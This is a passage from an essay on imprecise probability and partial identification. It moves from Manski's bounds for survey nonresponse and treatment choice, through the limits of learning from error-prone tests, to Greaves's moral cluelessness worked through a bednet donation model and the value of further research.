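A hundred answers at a 90% response rate are better, by this measure, than unlimited answers at 80%. Dominitz and Manski (2018), in *More data or better data*, conclude that better data can be preferable to more data long before a sample reaches the thousands. In 1954, three statisticians who reviewed Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour similarly thought it worth spending far more to interview one person who had refused than to interview someone new.

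Assumptions about the silent people also narrow the range, and cost nothing to make.

| Assumption about the silent people | Range for all adults |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48–0.68 |
| At least a tenth would say yes | 0.50–0.68 |
| Half are silent for reasons unrelated to their opinion | 0.53–0.64 |
| Between 40% and 80% would say yes | 0.56–0.64 |
| They have the same opinions as the people who answered | 0.60 |

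*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) makes the third kind of assumption about an HIV survey in Malawi. Some people's results were missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved, and the paper assumes that these reasons were unrelated to whether they had HIV. That seems safe for careless data collection but less safe for moving, since people may move because they are ill. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He thinks the assumption in the last row, which is standard practice, is rarely credible outside ideal experiments.

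Combining sources can help too. In Manski's example, data on three clinicians' patients gave ranges of 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1 for the probability of survival. If we can credibly assume that the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. These limits come from the two wider ranges, so leaving out the narrowest would not change the result.

Making no assumptions about missing answers can be too cautious. Dominitz and Manski discuss a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part. Of those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a reported margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. With no assumption about the other voters, Trump's share could have been anything from 0.7% to 99.4%. Election polls have usually missed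 by a few points, far less than this range allows, and that record is evidence about people who don't answer. Dominitz and Manski also show how pollsters can use such partial knowledge to narrow the range.

They recommend the midpoint to a pollster who must report one number, because it minimises the largest possible squared error. For the survey about the proposal, the midpoint is 0.58. But *Bounding MrP* (2026), on estimating local opinion without detailed census data, warns that such a range gives no reason to prefer one value inside it, and that "The midpoint is not a natural default." These positions are compatible, because 0.58 is a good report for someone who wants to limit the worst error, whether or not it is the right credence. The paper's ranges, for Swiss referendums and American opinion on same-sex marriage, were narrow enough to be informative, so a range that more data can't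 narrow need not be wide.

An agent can also act without narrowing the range. Suppose the same figures come from a trial of a new drug, in which researchers lost touch with 20% of the patients and 60% of the others recovered. The old drug cures exactly 53%. An agent following the worst-case rule keeps the old drug, because the new drug's recovery rate could be as low as 48%. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which an agent following this rule keeps the existing treatment whatever the data are.

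Manski prefers to minimise the largest regret. The new drug is better by this criterion, because keeping the old drug could forgo 0.15, while switching could lose 0.05. If doctors can divide the patients, they minimise the largest regret by giving the new drug to three quarters of them, which limits the regret to 0.0375 whichever drug is better. To settle which drug is better, the researchers should look for the lost patients. If they traced half of them and found that more than half of those had recovered, the new drug would be better whatever had happened to the rest.

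### Tests that make mistakes

A range can also fail to narrow when everyone answers the survey. An agent using Walley's model can't learn the colours of the marbles in a bag if it might misread a marble. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that the same problem affects any agent that starts with a vacuous range for a variable it observes only through measurements, if the results it gets would have been possible whatever the variable's true value.

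A health agency wants to know how common a disease is, using a test with a 1% error rate for both the healthy and the ill. It tests 100 people, and 50 are positive. If nobody were ill, all 50 would be false positives, so these results are about 10⁷⁰ times more probable if half the population is ill. But a near-ignorant agency's credal set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that nobody is ill. If "nobody" and "half" were the only two possibilities, a prior with odds of 10⁷² to 1 in favour of "nobody" would still give it a probability of almost 99% after the tests.

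The agency's range for the probability that the next person is ill therefore stays at 0 to 1, as it would with any error rate above zero. If the agency had a single uniform prior, an error rate of one in a million would barely change its conclusions. Piatti and colleagues infer that one should judge a test's imperfection relative to the weakness of the prior beliefs, not in absolute terms.

They examine some ways around the result. The agency might predict test results instead of illness, but if the test errs 1% of the time, its range for a positive result stays at 0.01 to 0.99. Or it might apply Walley's model to the results as if the test were perfect, and correct for errors afterwards. This can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose the test errs 5% of the time and 100 people all test negative. With *s* = 2, the model puts the probability that the next test is positive at no more than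 0.02. But 5% of tests would be positive even if nobody were ill, so the corrected probability of illness is below zero.

In practice, people who use Walley's model treat their observations as perfect. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that this has often worked well, and they regard the conflict with their theorem as an open problem. The assumption probably works because it lets ordinary data rule out extreme priors that nobody believed.

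More calls give the pollster no information about the silent people under any prior that treats their opinions as separate from those of the people who answer, so the pollster needs better data. More tests do change the estimate under each of the health agency's priors. The agency's range stays vacuous only because, however slowly one prior responds to evidence, the set includes another that responds more slowly, as in other cases of belief inertia. The agency therefore needs a smaller set, and it would be absurd to conclude from 50 positive results that testing is useless.

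### The distant effects of a donation

Some questions can't be answered by following up with people who didn't respond to a survey. Manski discusses climate models, which are run by several dozen groups. No one can reliably rank these models by how well they fit the past climate. He recommends that policymakers consider several credible models instead of averaging them into one forecast.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves finds a similar difficulty in ordinary charity. Helping someone across a road will change the distant future somehow, but there is no particular reason to expect the change to be good or bad. Greaves is concerned with choices where there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. ben.smith's forum post *Solving the moral cluelessness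 problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* (2021) quotes her account.

Greaves's example is giving bednets to protect children from malaria. The children who survive may have children of their own, and lower child mortality also affects birth rates. If the population grows, that might strain resources or increase the risk of a catastrophe. It might also mean more people with good lives, and less grief might make societies more stable. She explores the suggestion that rationality here requires a set of credences containing every probability function that the evidence supports equally well.

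The post's author sees no need for a set of probability distributions. On this view, a donor can estimate how bednets affect population, how population affects extinction risk, and so on, then combine the estimates into one distribution and choose the act with the highest expected value.

A small model, with invented numbers, shows what this involves. Suppose a donation does 1 unit of good now, and its distant effects are worth either +100 or −100. If the credence that they are good is *p*, the donation's expected value is

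1 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 99

The break-even probability is 0.495, so the lives saved now barely affect the decision. Suppose also that bednets raise the population with probability 0.6 and otherwise lower it, and that a larger population is better in the long run with probability *a*. If these questions are independent, then

*p* = 0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.4 + 0.2*a*

If a donor can't settle on a value of *a* between 0.2 and 0.8, their *p* ranges from 0.44 to 0.56 and the value of the donation ranges from −11 to +13.

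Someone who insists on a single number might choose *a* = 0.5 and donate, or *a* = 0.45 and refuse. Another participant in the discussion objected that the choice of number is arbitrary, because a donor with the same evidence could have started from different beliefs and made the opposite decision. Adding a probability distribution over *a* doesn't help much, since a donor who is unsure about *a* will probably be unsure about that distribution too.

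The post's author later quoted an example from Miriam Schoenfield. A detective has a lot of conflicting evidence about whether Smith or Jones committed a crime, including 68 witnesses who accuse Smith. The detective then learns that there were 69. If the detective's credence in Smith's guilt was exactly 1/2, the extra witness should make Smith the more likely culprit, but Schoenfield thinks the detective may reasonably remain undecided. Similarly, a slightly favourable piece of evidence raises the bednet donor's whole range a little, but leaves some of it below 0.495.

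### Research on the wrong question

The donor could pay for research instead of deciding now. The model contains two unanswered questions, and answering one would have quite different effects from answering the other.

| What the donor learns | Range for *p* afterwards | Value of learning it, across the set |
|---|---|---|
| Whether bednets raise or lower the population | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 24 |
| Whether a larger population is better | 0.6 if it is, 0.4 if it isn't | 3.8 to 10 |

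Demographers can at least study how bednets affect population, but whatever they find widens the range from 0.44–0.56 to 0.2–0.8. This is dilation, and population growth plays the role of the coin that selected an urn. Before the research, the donor didn't know which way the population would move, so it mattered less whether growth was good. The demographic research is very valuable according to a member of the set with *a* near 0.2 or 0.8, but worthless according to one with *a* = 0.5.

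Knowing whether a larger population is better would settle the choice, and it would be worth at least 3.8 under every member of the set, nearly four times the immediate good the donation does. But nobody knows how to find out. Manski compares researchers who measure what they can instead of what they need to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The donor who funds a demographic study may also be paying for what can be measured instead of what the choice requires.

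If a study of the useful question gave the right answer 80% of the time, an unfavourable result would only lower *a* from 0.8 to 0.5, and donating would still have positive expected value. The study would therefore be worthless under that member of the set. It would have to be right at least about 82% of the time to be worth anything under every member. Research on whether the world is better off with more people, centuries from now, is unlikely to be that reliable.

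### Do forced choices reveal a number?

A donor has to give the money or keep it. Critics of indeterminacy argue that this choice reveals a credence, since anyone who donates must think that *p* is at least 0.495. That follows only if the donor was maximising expected total value. Someone who donates because children are dying of malaria hasn't expressed a view about the distant future by donating.

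A long series of forced choices, with different amounts of immediate good at stake, would probably reveal a point at which the donor switches options. That point might reflect the donor's credence, but it might equally reflect a habit for breaking ties, such as using the midpoint of the range. Naming a number under pressure doesn't show that the evidence supported it. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted by another participant in the forum discussion, says that his brain no more contains an expected value for giving to a malaria charity than the mug on his desk does.

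Defenders of indeterminacy therefore suggest choosing in two steps. The agent first applies maximality, then chooses among the remaining options for reasons that don't depend on estimating all the consequences, such as a duty to help people in danger or a rule against causing certain harms. In the bednet model, both donating and refusing remain after the first step, and the duty to help people in danger could then favour donating.

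Andreas Mogensen has pointed out that the first step is very permissive: with severe enough uncertainty about the long run, maximality doesn't even rank the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, above the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Some philosophers think this refutes indeterminate credences. Defenders reply that maximality works well for everyday goals, since walking blindfolded into traffic is dangerous on every sensible probability function. On their view, it gives little guidance about charity only because the donor wants to account for everything that will ever happen.

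This reply is reasonable, but it means that whether the second step affects what the donor should do depends on exactly where the range ends. If *p* ranged only from 0.44 to 0.49, maximality would forbid the donation, regardless of the duty to rescue. If the top of the range were raised to 0.50, the choice would depend entirely on that duty.

### Where does the range come from?

The pollster can derive 0.48 and 0.68 from the survey. The donor has no such source for the limits of 0.2 and 0.8, and critics reasonably ask why they aren't 0.25 and 0.85. If a single probability would be arbitrary, a range seems worse because it requires two arbitrary numbers.

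Defenders answer that people reach the limits by the same reflection that produces a single credence, but without the last step of forcing a choice among values that seem equally defensible. They admit that the limits are vague and say that an exact range only roughly models a vague state of mind. They argue that some arbitrariness in the model doesn't justify adding more. This answer is fair if any sensible choice of limits would lead to the same decision. That is usually true in the bednet model, because any range for *a* that extends on both sides of 0.475 leaves the choice open. The answer is much less convincing when the top of the range is close to the break-even point.

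Another criticism is that such ranges reflect unfinished thinking. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi may be unsure whether it is even, but a computer would settle the matter. Perhaps the donor's range would also shrink with more thought, from 0.2–0.8 to 0.3–0.7 and eventually to a point. In Levi's terms, the donor's probability would then be imprecise rather than indeterminate. Because the two can feel the same, a donor can't easily tell whether endless reflection would leave a single number or a wide range.

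The difference matters a great deal to a donor who is considering a year of study, though it may not matter much to one who must decide today. Greaves mentions Amanda Askell's suggestion that people feel uneasy about these choices because they would rather do more research first. Greaves finds this plausible, but thinks that all the evidence she could gather in her lifetime would obviously not resolve some of the questions. According to the forum post, however, a year of work might produce a reasonable estimate, and a lifetime might show, say, a 52% chance that a charity does good overall.

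In the bednet model, the donation is worth +5 at a credence of 52%, so even this modest conclusion would be valuable if it were correct. But the credence would have to be accurate, because the donation is worth +1 at 50% and −1 at 49%. The post's author is uneasy about the implications, because a tiny change in the estimate could turn a policy of encouraging births into one of preventing them, with little regard for what individuals want.

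### Whether a best guess beats none

Good forecasters give exact probabilities for political events, and their forecasts beat chance by a wide margin. A forecaster who answered "somewhere between 30% and 70%" to every hard question would throw away useful information. Similarly, in the classifier experiments, an ordinary classifier's guesses were still informative on the textures that the credal classifier left undecided.

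Those guesses could be checked against the answers. In the best-known studies of political forecasting, Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Nobody has scored forecasts of how bednets will affect the next thousand years, so a donor can't tell whether their intuitions about those effects are slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

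Even a small difference in accuracy matters. Suppose distant effects are good half the time, and a donor gives only when their best guess is that the effects will be good. If the guess is right 51% of the time, this policy is worth 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for always giving. If it is right 49% of the time, the policy is worth −0.5. A best guess is therefore better than none only if it is right more often than chance, and shared biases could easily make it right less often. But the donor has no positive reason to expect their judgement to be worse than chance, so ignoring it completely would be an overreaction. The forecasting record supports, at most, giving a best guess some weight on questions that resemble the ones forecasters have answered.

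### When research is slow, costly or risky

In *On Cluelessness*, a series of forum posts, Buhler imagines a billionaire who wants to give a fortune to either dog shelters or cat shelters and asks an adviser which would be better overall. The gift will affect how people live, what they buy and eventually much else. Buhler thinks the adviser should have no opinion about which is better overall.

One reply is that the question is very hard but not hopeless. A team that studied it for months would probably end up leaning one way, but what it learned might be worth a few dollars while the study cost thousands. On this view, cluelessness is a practical limit, and it is often sensible to leave a wide range wide. Defenders of a more radical cluelessness answer that the team would still have missed important considerations, and that we have no reason to assume the good and bad ones it missed cancel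 out. On both views, the adviser shouldn't order the study.

For the bednet donor, a conclusive answer about population is worth at least 3.8 under every member of the set, so it would be worth buying at any lower price. If waiting for the answer means that the donation comes too late to do its 1 unit of immediate good, that threshold falls to 3. There is no price at which a study that is right only 80% of the time would be worth buying under every member, although at a low price it would still be worth buying under many members in the middle of the range. E-admissibility and maximality would then permit the donor to buy the study but not require it.

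Research can also have distant effects, such as drawing money away from better projects or producing findings that encourage people to do something harmful. If those effects are worth anything from −5 to +5, even free and conclusive research could do more harm than good under some members of the set. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to information that leaves the value of every outcome unchanged. The donor then faces the same problem about the research as about the bednets, and would face it again with a second study of whether to do the first.
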